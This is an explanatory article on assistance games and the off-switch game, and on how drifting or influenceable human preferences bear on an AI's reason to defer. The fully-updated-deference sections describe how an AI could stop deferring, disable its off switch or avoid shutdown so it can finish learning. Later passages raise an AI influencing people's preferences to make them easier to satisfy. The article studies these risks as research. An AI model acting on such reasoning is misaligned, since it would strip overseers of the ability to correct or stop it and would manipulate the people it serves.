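# Changing and influenceable human preferences as a source of lasting uncertainty for AI

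## Why uncertainty about preferences was expected to make an AI defer

Researchers usually build an artificial intelligence (AI) system by giving it an objective and a method for pursuing it. The control problem is how people can keep a very capable system answerable to them, and in particular how they can stop it when its objective turns out to be wrong. In one family of proposals, designers set the AI to serve a person's preferences but leave it uncertain about what those preferences are, and it learns about them from what the person says and does. Proponents argue that this uncertainty gives the AI a reason to let the person correct it or switch it off.

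The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interfere with had better be sure of that purpose, but people are bad at stating their purposes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the best policy under that reward is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. An off switch is a limited safeguard, because a machine cannot achieve most objectives once it is off and so has a reason to keep people from using the switch. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that a coffee-fetching robot would not need a survival instinct to do this. It would only need to work out that it cannot fetch coffee when it is off.

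Russell's alternative rests on three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain about what they are. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

### Reward functions and beliefs

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each outcome or action, and in this literature it represents what a person prefers. In backgammon, every move gets zero until the game ends, when the reward is a number between −192 and +192 that depends on who won, how, and for what stake. Russell separates these immediate rewards from the utility of a situation, which is the sum of all the rewards a person can expect from then on. Smelling a rose has a small positive reward and pricking a finger a negative one, but the utility of being in the garden that morning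 differs enormously between someone about to marry and someone about to start a prison sentence. Adding up rewards this way assumes what economists call stationary preferences, which roughly means that a person ranks two futures the same way whether they begin today or tomorrow.

An AI that does not know the reward function can still have a belief about it, in the form of a probability distribution that gives each possible reward function a probability, with the probabilities summing to one. When the AI gets new evidence, it updates this belief by conditionalization. The new probability of a hypothesis is the old probability that the hypothesis and the evidence are both true, divided by the old probability of the evidence.

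Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person values *p* paperclips and *q* staples at θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q*, where θ is a number between 0 and 1. This θ is the preference parameter, which determines the person's reward function. The AI begins with every value of θ equally likely. It then watches her make two items, knowing that she will make two staples if θ is below one third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each in between. When she makes two staples, the AI rules out values of one third or more and treats the remaining values as equally likely, with a mean of one sixth.

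Now the AI must produce something itself, either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Before it watched her, the mean of θ was one half, so 90 of either item had an expected value of 45, and making 50 of each, with a value of 50, was the better choice. After it watched her, the mean was one sixth, so 90 staples have an expected value of 75. Averaged over the three things she might have done, watching first raises the expected value of the AI's output from 50 to about 67. The increase comes entirely from learning something about her preferences before choosing.

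### The assistance game

An assistance game is a formal model of this arrangement in which a person and an AI share the person's reward function, but only the person knows it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is the original and simplest version. The game starts with a random draw of a state of the world and a value of θ, the reward parameters, from a distribution that both players know. Only the person sees θ. In every round, both players observe the state, act, and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The state then changes before the next round, but θ stays the same because the reward parameters are defined as "static".

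The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers the reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead researcher on the assistance game, described in an interview with Filan (2021) how the method fails when applied naively. A robot that watches a person's morning routine and adopts the inferred goals as its own will wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, the robot has coffee ready by the time the person has finished washing.

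The person also has a reason to teach the AI what she prefers. Suppose her θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. Two staples would be worth 1.02 to her and one of each only 1.00, so if she were acting alone she would make two staples. But an AI that sees her make two staples will go on to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while an AI that sees her make one of each will make the mixed batch, worth 50. She does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 to send the clearer signal. So when people act in front of an AI that is learning from them, they are partly communicating with it.

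When Russell says that the person "knows" the reward function, he means only that she acts as if she knew it. She may be unable to state it, much as people can tell "cat" from "cut" by ear without being able to write down the acoustic rule.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a person and an AI can do as well as possible together even if the AI's behaviour depends only on the current state of the world and its belief about θ. That belief includes everything the AI has learned from the person and its remaining uncertainty about θ.

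### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is a small assistance game about deference, which means letting a person approve, correct or stop an action instead of acting on one's own estimate. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the AI three choices. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, which has a payoff of zero, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the AI off. The AI can choose whether to be overseen because the model is meant to measure its incentive to escape oversight.

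*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sets out in full a worked example from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob does not know what the booking is worth to her and treats every value between −40 and 60 as equally likely. The average is 10, so booking at once is worth 10, while doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks, Alice will approve whenever the value is zero or more, which happens with 60% probability and gives an average value of 30. Otherwise she refuses and the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

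Asking beats booking by 8, and it is easy to see where the 8 comes from. The bookings that Alice would refuse have an average value of −20 and a probability of 40%, so asking spares her an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8. The general formula for the AI's incentive to defer, written Δ, compares deferring with the better of the two alternatives:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

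Here U is the value of the action to the person, and E is an average over the AI's belief. The first term is what the AI would forgo by switching itself off (18 in the hotel case), and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once (8). Neither can be negative. If the AI thinks the action could be good or bad, both terms are positive and deferring is strictly the best choice, provided the person chooses rationally.

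The gain from waiting depends on Alice knowing something that Rob does not, so that her refusal is evidence that the booking is bad for her. If a coin replaced her and approved 60% of the time regardless of what the hotel is worth to her, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than booking outright. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with lightning. A bolt that happens to disable the AI carries no information about whether its plan was good, so the AI gains nothing by leaving itself exposed to it.

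This argument for deference is closely related to a general result about information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent never expects to do worse by learning before it decides, provided it maximises expected utility, can learn without losing utility in the process and is certain to update by conditionalization. Rob can learn before deciding by asking Alice. Learning is less valuable when there is less to learn. Neth reruns the hotel example with a more confident Rob, who puts the value between −10 and 90.

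| | Value between −40 and 60 | Value between −10 and 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | 40 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask Alice | 18 | 40.5 |
| Gain from asking | 8 | 0.5 |

Rob still asks, but asking gains only half a unit of value, so a small penalty for interrupting Alice would be enough to stop Rob from asking. In the off-switch paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI's incentive to defer falls to zero as its uncertainty does. Designers could make an AI defer more readily by giving it more uncertainty than its evidence warrants, but it would then serve the person worse, and the loss would grow with the number of actions it has to choose among.

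### Fully updated deference

If an AI defers to a person because of something the person knows, it would lose that reason to defer if it could learn the same thing another way. This objection, called fully updated deference, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) retells it for general readers.

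To see the objection in the hotel example, suppose that Rob can work out exactly what this hotel is worth to Alice from ten years of her bookings, complaints and bank statements. Rob then books only if the value is zero or more. Before the search, that plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18, the same as asking Alice. Her approval now adds nothing, and if there is any chance that she will press the wrong button, asking is worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that the person's decision about the switch is the only source of information about what she wants in their game, and that with other sources available, an AI may do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

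The objection also applies before the AI has finished learning. An AI that can foresee learning everything later has a reason to avoid being switched off now, since being off would prevent it from finishing. It could also stop deferring without ever becoming certain. In an exchange with Russell published by Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky said this happens when the AI no longer expects further evidence to resolve its remaining uncertainty. That moment matters because, as Russell himself notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, unresolvable uncertainty has no effect on what an agent should do. The agent can replace the possible reward functions with their average and pursue that. An uncertain AI therefore behaves differently from one with a fixed objective only if it might get more evidence.

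An AI that had learned a person's preferences correctly might do little harm if it stopped deferring. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that nobody would need the off switch if the designers had set up the inference properly and the uncertainty had gone. The danger is an AI that has finished learning and is wrong. Astral Codex Ten imagines one whose faulty way of interpreting people has left it set on filling the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Its makers argue that it should let them shut it down because they know the colour and it does not. It asks them what the colour is, they tell it, and it has no remaining reason to defer. Russell replies that no sensible starting belief would lead an AI to such a conclusion. He and Yudkowsky did not settle the matter.

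### A target that may move

Filan put the objection to Hadfield-Menell, saying that the AI will eventually learn all that human behaviour can teach it and then have no reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell answered that this is "not necessarily true" if preferences can drift. He did not develop the point in detail, but it challenges an assumption behind both the off-switch result and the objection, that θ is a single value fixed before the AI starts to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ended their paper on the assistance game with the hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose", which also requires the purpose to stay fixed.

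Alice's preferences may change. She might value the hotel at 50 in March and, after a pay cut or a new baby, at −20 in October. A change like this, which the AI did not cause, is drift. From ten years of records, Rob can learn a good deal about the Alice who made those bookings, but perhaps less about the Alice who is travelling next week. If people keep changing, does the AI ever finish learning? If not, is the remaining uncertainty the kind that made asking worth 18 in the example, where Alice can tell Rob something it can't find out any other way?

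Influence, meaning a change in a person's preferences that would not have happened had the AI done nothing, poses a harder problem. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists the plasticity of human preferences among the open problems of the approach, and asks how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. Russell also claims there that social media algorithms already learn to make their users more predictable. Good's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that learning does not change the agent's utilities. Neth observes that this assumption could fail in the hotel example, because Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants. If Rob can make Alice want expensive hotels, it is unclear what Rob can learn from her approval.

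## Kinds of preference change, and how to tell change from noise

Suppose Rob has booked large city-centre hotels for Alice for years, and she has approved every one. This week he proposes another and she refuses. The refusal has at least five possible explanations, and only some involve a change in what she wants.

She may have misread the price or answered while half asleep. This is noise, meaning variation in what a person says or chooses while the underlying preference stays the same.

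Her circumstances may be different. If she has always wanted to sleep within walking distance of her meetings, and this week's meeting is at the airport, the same preference leads to a different answer. The pay cut in the earlier example is also a change in circumstances if the reward function includes Alice's income. If it leaves income out, the effect of the pay cut will look like a change in preference, so the line between circumstances and preferences depends partly on how the designers write the reward function.

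Alice may be finding out what she likes. Perhaps she first tried a small guesthouse last month, when the large hotels were full, and slept better than she had in years. In that case, guesthouses had suited her all along, but she hadn't known it.

Her preferences may have drifted. She was right that she enjoyed large hotels, but she has since grown tired of them, or has thought about their cost and decided the money should go elsewhere. Change through reflection counts as drift as long as Rob did not cause it.

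Finally, Rob may have influenced Alice. Suppose Rob has spent a year listing guesthouses first and describing them warmly. Alice now wants guesthouses, but she would still want large hotels if Rob had done nothing.

The refusal looks the same in every case, so Rob would need further evidence to tell them apart.

| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Noise | Alice often gives the other answer if Rob asks again within the hour, and her answers disagree no more after a year than after an hour |
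| New circumstances | Her old answer returns when the meetings move back to the centre |
| Discovery | The change follows her first stays in guesthouses and levels off as she gains experience, and she regards her earlier bookings as mistakes |
| Drift | The change lasts, appears without new experience of the options and grows with time, and she thinks her earlier bookings were right for her then |
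| Influence | Similar travellers whose assistants did not promote guesthouses still choose large hotels |

Alice's bookings alone often won't show why her choices changed. Discovery and drift can produce the same sequence of choices, and then only Alice's own account of her past choices can distinguish them. Detecting Rob's influence requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without him, which her bookings don't show.

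### How often people change their answers

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people give different answers to the same moral question. They asked members of the public to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient's profile listed eight facts, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependents, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Participants made 60 of these choices in each of up to five sessions. A session took about 22 minutes, and the gap between sessions averaged around 45 hours. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and 132 of those completed all five.

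Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people would not recognise them. Seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient in the two easiest pairs, while the facts were split four to four in the two hardest. On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6–20% of the time, and more often on the harder pairs. Someone who tossed a coin every time would do so 34–38% of the time, depending on how many sessions they completed. The answers therefore gave information about people's preferences, although any single answer to a hard pair could mislead.

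To see whether people were changing their minds or just answering unsteadily, the researchers added a second measure. For each person and each session, they fitted a statistical model that predicted the person's choices from the eight facts. They then checked how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random pairs, and corrected for chance:

stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

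If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, their score is 0.6. If a person's answers flip while her model stays the same, she is probably weighing the facts as before and answering noisily. If her model changes, she may be weighing the facts differently. Splitting the participants at the median on both measures gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Model of the person | People | What happened over the sessions |
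|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few facts, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more facts, then narrowed in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many facts throughout, with little change in their weights |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most facts, and changed their weights considerably |

The 55 people in the third row best fit the description of noise. The narrowing in the first two rows is harder to interpret, because people may have grown tired and started taking shortcuts, or worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should ignore the change in the first case and may need to follow it in the second. They conclude that researchers cannot tell the two cases apart from people's choices alone, even over several sessions, and that future studies should also ask people for their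 reasons.

They also argue that the instability was more than noise, because it was greater when a person found the pair difficult, used more facts or took longer to decide. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because noise would also produce more reversed answers on difficult pairs. A small random error reverses a close choice more easily than a clear one. A model fitted to 60 noisy answers will also differ somewhat from one session to the next even if the person has not changed.

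A better test is whether disagreement grows with the time between sessions. Noise should cause about as much disagreement between sessions a week apart as between sessions two days apart, while drift should cause more over the longer gap. Agreement between the models did fall as the gap grew, but only weakly (rank correlation −0.12). The repeated questions within each session could have improved the test, because few people change their moral views in 22 minutes, so answers that changed within a session give an estimate of noise alone. However, the published stability score pools these repeats with those that came days later.

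Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a language model trained on half of everyone's answers, pooled together, the gap was 5 points, but it predicted every group less accurately than the neural network did.

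In another test, a network trained on one session was used to predict answers in later ones. For people unstable on both measures, its errors increased with the number of questions since the training session. The increase was statistically significant when the network was trained on the first, third or fourth session, and narrowly missed significance for the second. Pure noise would make the error rate high but flat, so the increase is the study's best sign that some people's preferences really were changing, although growing fatigue could have contributed.

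All this took place within about two weeks, with lay people making hypothetical choices. Panel studies, which put the same questions to the same people over months or years, can detect slower change, but they are noisy too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) describes a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people who answered the same question months apart gave essentially random answers on several political issues. Many respondents may have had no opinion either time, so a low correlation between two waves of a survey is poor evidence that values drifted. To estimate a rate of drift over years, researchers would also need to repeat some questions after a short gap and subtract the disagreement they find there.

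### When there is no settled preference

Converse's respondents are hard to place in the fivefold distinction, because noise as defined above is variation around an existing preference. Ghafouri and colleagues use the term non-attitude for an answer from someone who has no opinion but responds anyway. They distinguish this from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. An observer can learn something about what the person cares about from a constructed preference, but wording the question differently may produce a different answer.

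They looked for both in data from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a chatbot's responses and developers train it to produce highly rated ones. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a routine greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version at 0. Across three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

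The researchers also examined 44 cases in which a rater had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, 4 to confusion about the task and only 1 to a real but unsettled view. They assigned these labels using their own judgement of whether each exchange gave the rater anything to have a preference about.

Averaging over many raters does not necessarily cancel out errors like these. In the harmfulness data, the more consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. An AI that treated every rating as a report of a preference would infer changing preferences where some raters had no preference at all, and its estimate would lean towards permissiveness.

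Ratings can also change because the rater's standard depends on the situation. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a paper on training AI agents with live human ratings, suggests that people reward an agent for trying early in training but later expect it to reach the goal, so the same behaviour gets a good rating at first and a bad one later. In the longer tasks, the paper found no clear link between how similar two stretches of behaviour were and how similar their ratings were. That fits its explanation, but careless rating would produce much the same result.

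### People who are still finding out what they like

Researchers have studied discovery mostly with mathematical models and simulations. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) adapt a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. In their version, the person suggests a machine to the AI, the AI decides which machine to play, and only the person sees the payout. The payouts represent how much she likes each option, and their averages never change, so she is learning about a fixed preference.

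If the person already knows what she likes and only slips occasionally, the AI can copy her most frequent choice, and its total expected loss stays finite. The same rule can fail permanently with someone who is still learning what she likes. Suppose Alice's first night in a guesthouse happens to be bad. She goes back to large hotels, Rob takes those bookings as evidence that she prefers them and books more, and neither tries a guesthouse again. Chan and colleagues prove that a person who always picks what has worked best so far and an AI that copies her can get stuck on the worse option in this way.

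They then simulated 50 rounds with four options and five learning strategies. For four of the strategies, help from an AI that wrongly assumed the person knew her preferences was worse than no help. For the learner who usually picked the option that had done best so far, help from an AI with the right model increased total reward by about 2.1 units, while help from an AI with the wrong assumption reduced it by about 4. For three of the five strategies, the AI with the wrong assumption had a worse estimate of the person's preferences after watching only five choices than before it started. The simulated learners were all simple algorithms, and people may learn differently.

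In one variant, the AI had to choose in each round between acting itself and letting the person act. It learned to try the options evenly at first so that the person could see what they were like, then to let her choose while it watched, and finally to pick what it took to be the best option without consulting her. The last phase is fully updated deference again, so the problem still arises when a person is discovering a fixed preference, only later.

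The opening phase also shows how easily help with discovery could be mistaken for influence. If Rob books Alice into three guesthouses and she then starts choosing them herself, Rob has changed her behaviour. This counts as discovery in the model because the designers fixed the payouts in advance, but outside the model somebody has to establish whether Alice liked guesthouses before Rob booked them.

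Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, studied tasks that involve a series of moves rather than a single choice, and in which the person also has to learn how her surroundings work. In a simulated grid world, the observer started by giving each of 25 possible reward functions a probability of 4%. After 181 demonstrations by a learner, an observer that assumed fixed behaviour gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. Treating someone with fixed behaviour as a learner worked about as badly. An observer that correctly allowed for learning usually did much better, even when it had some details of the learning process wrong.

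Giles and Chan also found that learners can reveal more about their preferences than experts do. If two buttons each dispense an apple or a banana at random, someone who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so her choices don't show which fruit she likes. Someone who is still learning will press the same button again after getting the fruit she wanted and switch after getting the other one. An observer that assumes her behaviour is fixed will miss the information in these changes.

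Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that there is a limit to how much an observer can learn this way. If the observer knows only that a person's average loss from not picking the best option shrinks towards zero, it can identify her favourite option but is not guaranteed to learn how she ranks the rest. Someone who picks the first option every time may care about nothing else, or may like all the options equally, and her behaviour is the same either way. If Alice's favourite guesthouse is full, Rob may not know which one to book instead. Rob can do better if Alice settles into picking each option more often the more she likes it, because the frequencies then reveal her whole ranking. How much an AI can learn from someone who is still learning therefore depends heavily on what it assumes about her mistakes.

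### Transformative experience

These models all assume that the person has a fixed reward function to be discovered. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices where that assumption seems to fail. Her examples include having a first child and, as a thought experiment, becoming a vampire. Such an experience teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way, and it also changes what she cares about. She cannot imagine the outcome beforehand well enough to judge how good it would be for her, and the preferences she would use to judge it will change.

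Alice's new baby, which lowered the value of the hotel from 50 to −20 in the earlier example, may be a case of this kind. Part of the fall could come from new circumstances, if nobody else can look after the child. Part could be discovery, if she finds that she hates being away overnight, and part could be drift, if her career now matters less to her. The tests in the first table give mixed results. The change follows a new experience, as discovery does, but Alice need not think her old bookings were mistakes. Asking her to judge her earlier choices also helps less than usual, because the experience has changed her.

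Other parents can tell her how things turned out for them, but Paul argues that if she relies on their reports alone, she is no longer choosing from her own point of view. Paul suggests that someone in this position ask whether she wants to discover what the new life, and the preferences that come with it, will be like.

This is a problem for the assistance game, in which the person acts as if she knew θ. Alice may know her current θ, but not the θ she will have after the baby arrives. With records from thousands of new parents, Rob might predict it better than she can. If Rob asks her beforehand, she can say whether she wants a child, but much less about which hotels she will want a year later.

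## Whether drifting preferences keep an AI uncertain

In answer to Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that an AI might never finish learning if preferences drift. The simplest way to check this is to model a preference that changes at random and work out how closely an AI can track it. Statisticians call the standard model of this kind the local level model.

Let θ be the value to Alice of a night in a city-centre hotel, in units of ten points, so a hotel worth 50 points to her has θ = 5. Between trips, θ changes by a random step with an average of zero and a variance of q. On each trip, Rob observes θ plus noise with variance r through what Alice says or does about the hotel. The steps and the noise are normally distributed and independent of each other and of everything that came before. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so its square root gives the size of a typical error.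 If r is 4, Rob's observation is typically off by 2 units, or 20 points.

### A floor under uncertainty

Suppose first that θ never moves, so q = 0. It is easiest to work with precision, which is one divided by the variance, because the precisions of independent observations add up. Each observation contributes 1/r, so if Rob starts with no information, his precision after n observations is n/r. His variance is then r/n, which falls towards zero as n grows. His best estimate is the plain average of his observations. Sabatini (2026) describes this average as a special case of the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy observations, in *Is the sample mean a Kalman filter in disguise?*

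When q is above zero, Rob's uncertainty falls with each observation and rises again before the next. Write P for the variance of his estimate just before he observes Alice and V for the variance just after. *The Kalman Filter*, a textbook chapter, gives the two steps of the calculation:

1. The observation adds precision, so 1/V = 1/P + 1/r, which is the same as V = Pr/(P + r).
2. The drift before the next trip adds variance, so the next P is V + q.

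At first an observation removes more variance than the drift puts back, and P falls. As P falls, each observation removes less, until it removes exactly q. From then on P is the same on every trip, and the two steps combine into one equation:

P = Pr/(P + r) + q

Multiplying both sides by P + r and cancelling Pr leaves P² − qP − qr = 0. The positive solution of this quadratic is

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2

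and the variance after an observation is V = P − q. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) gives the same steady state for the case r = 1.

With q = 1 and r = 4, Rob's uncertainty after each observation soon stops falling. The figures in this table and the next are worked examples from the formulas, not measurements of real people.

| Observations so far | Variance if θ is fixed | Variance if θ drifts (q = 1) |
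|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.56 |

Old evidence loses its value when preferences drift. Once the variance has settled, Rob moves his estimate 39% of the way towards each new observation, and the weight on every older observation shrinks by the same 39%. The last six trips therefore carry 95% of the weight, and Rob learns little more about what Alice wants now from ten years of bookings than from the last six.

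When people's preferences drift, the AI's uncertainty about them can't fall below some minimum, which depends on how well the AI can observe and predict the changes.

| Case | q | r | Variance before observing | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy observations | 1 | 4 | 2.56 (typical error 16 points) | 1.56 (12.5 points) |
| Precise observations | 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 (10 points) | 0.04 (2 points) |
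| Precise observations, with 90% of the step variance foreseen | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.13 (3.6 points) | 0.03 (1.7 points) |

More precise observation mostly reduces Rob's uncertainty just after he looks. V approaches zero as the observation noise does, but P cannot fall below q, because θ has moved since Rob last looked. Prediction lowers both P and V. If Rob can foresee part of a step, such as the change after the birth of Alice's baby, he adjusts his estimate in advance, and only the unforeseen part adds to his uncertainty. An AI could also lower q by influencing people to change in more predictable ways.

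Rob's uncertainty has a floor only if his model includes drift. Suppose θ drifts with q = 1 but Rob assumes it is fixed, as in the original assistance game. After 100 trips, he averages all 100 observations and concludes that his variance is r/n = 0.04, a typical error of 2 points. But his average lags behind the current θ, which adds a variance of q(n − 1)(2n − 1)/6n, or about 33, so his typical error is actually 57 points. Changing preferences therefore keep an AI uncertain only if it expects them to change.

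### Learning how a person changes

Rob can be uncertain about both Alice's current θ and the law by which θ changes, which in this model is determined by q. Drift renews his uncertainty about θ on every trip, but if the law is stable, he can learn it once and for all.

Rob could estimate q and r by comparing observations different numbers of trips apart. Two observations k trips apart differ by k random steps plus the noise in each observation, so the variance of the difference is kq + 2r. With q = 1 and r = 4, the variance is 9 for consecutive trips, 18 for trips ten apart and 108 for trips a hundred apart. If Rob plots this variance against k, the slope of the line is q and its intercept is 2r. The kidney-allocation study could apply the same test for drift only weakly because it was short. Even with a record long enough to tell him exactly how changeable Alice's preferences are, Rob could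 remain uncertain about what she wants today.

Learning the law that governs how Alice's preferences change can also lower the floor on Rob's uncertainty. Some of what he first treats as random may turn out to follow Alice's workload or the season, and once he has found the pattern, only the remainder counts towards q. So q depends on how much Rob knows as well as on how much Alice changes, and a more capable AI could face a lower q with the same Alice. How far q could fall is an empirical question about people. The law may also change, for instance if Alice becomes more settled with age, and then Rob has to keep tracking q as well.

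*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) extends the steady-state result to many moving quantities at once, provided, roughly, that the observations carry information about each of them. A person's behavior may not carry information about every preference. If Alice's bookings never depend on how she feels about where her pension fund invests, Rob's uncertainty about that preference has no steady state under this kind of drift and grows by q every period until he finds another way to observe the preference.

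### Sudden changes

Preferences can also stay the same for years and then jump. If each trip has a 1% chance of a jump with variance 100, the average variance per trip is q = 1, the same as with a small step every time. But on 99 trips out of 100, Rob's old estimate still holds, and if his observations are precise, he is right to be nearly certain. On the other trip, he is typically wrong by 100 points.

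Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, call an assistant "confidently wrong" when it acts on an outdated preference without asking. Their assistant, built on a language model, keeps written notes on what a user likes. It asks before acting if an instruction is ambiguous and the notes contain nothing relevant, and it revises the notes if the user corrects it afterwards. In their illustration, the assistant learns that a user, Kate, likes Coke. It brings her one when she is sleepy and learns that she prefers tea when sleepy. The next time she is sleepy it brings her tea, but by now she prefers coffee. It does not ask first because its notes already contain an answer.

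The researchers prove two results about how many mistakes such an assistant will make. The result about drift assumes that the user's preferences switch a limited number of times and that the instructions are never ambiguous to the assistant. An assistant that never uses feedback after acting makes mistakes in proportion to the number of rounds, because nothing it sees before acting shows that a switch has happened. An assistant that updates after its first mistake makes at most about one mistake per switch. Over 1,000 rounds with five switches, the second assistant makes at most about five mistakes, while the first makes mistakes in some fixed fraction of the rounds.

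The other result is that when a user's preferences stay the same but the assistant doesn't fully know them, asking before acting quickly reduces mistakes. If each question divides the possibilities evenly among four answers, two questions cut the expected errors on ambiguous rounds to about a sixteenth.

The result about drift depends on an assistant that asks only when it finds the instruction ambiguous. If Rob believed that every trip carried a 1% chance of a jump in preferences, he would grow less confident as he went longer without evidence. After 50 trips with no feedback, he would put the chance of at least one jump at about 40% and have good reason to ask. The written notes don't become less certain with age in this way. Relying on feedback after acting also requires the assistant to make a mistake and the user to notice it, which is tolerable when the mistake is the wrong soft drink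 but much less so when it can't be undone.

Steady drift and sudden jumps call for different ways of learning. Keskin and Zeevi's *Chasing Demand* studies a seller who sets a price in each period and sees how much customers buy, but doesn't know how demand responds to price or how that response will change. To handle gradual change, the seller discounts old sales data, either by using only a recent window or by giving older sales less weight, much as Rob's estimate does. To detect jumps, the seller repeatedly tests for a significant change in demand.

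Keskin and Zeevi prove that the seller can do substantially better with jumps than with gradual changes, even though a single jump can make all the accumulated data worthless. This is because gradual changes can be practically undetectable and still cost the seller a lot of revenue. An assistant may likewise find it easier to notice that Alice has had a baby than that she is slowly tiring of large hotels.

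### The online assistance game

The drift model leaves out an important part of the assistance game: the person chooses her actions partly to inform the AI. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues including Russell, studies a version of the game that keeps this feature and lets θ change.

The person and the assistant play T rounds. The person's preferences for all rounds are set before play begins, and their sequence can be arbitrary. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees her action, but not her preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The assistant observes the reward, but cannot tell what a different response would have earned.

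Suppose that on each trip Alice wants a quiet hotel, a central one or one with a pool, and that she communicates with Rob by pressing one of two buttons. A policy for Alice specifies which button to press for each preference, and a policy for Rob specifies which hotel to book for each button. The buttons have no meaning at the start, so they have to settle on a code while they are already earning rewards.

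Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward actually earned)

With α = 1, the comparison would be with the best pair. The researchers use α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, because the best pair can be too hard to compute. With two buttons, Rob can use at most two hotels, so he and Alice need to find the two that would suit her on the most trips. With many buttons and hotels, this becomes the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose a fixed number of sets that together cover as many items as possible. Guaranteeing more than 63% of the best coverage is NP-hard, so computer scientists know of no efficient method and doubt that one exists. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the same limit applies to efficient learning in their game, unless two classes of problem called RP and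 NP turn out to be the same. The factor comes from the difficulty of the computation and would be there even if preferences never drifted.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, if the person and the assistant learn separately, their regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4). If they agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a new plan through a string of actions, it grows no faster than T^(1/2), which is the best possible rate. Both rates are slower than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Over 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, T^(3/4) is 1,000, or 0.1 per round, and T^(1/2) is 100, or 0.01 per round.

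The person's algorithm uses the preferences she has had so far to work out a good pair of policies, one for her and one for the assistant. She follows her policy, and the algorithm rarely changes the pair. The assistant runs a separate learning process for each of her possible actions. For example, when she presses the left of two buttons, the assistant updates only what it has learned about that button. Its learning method can adapt when she occasionally changes what the button means.

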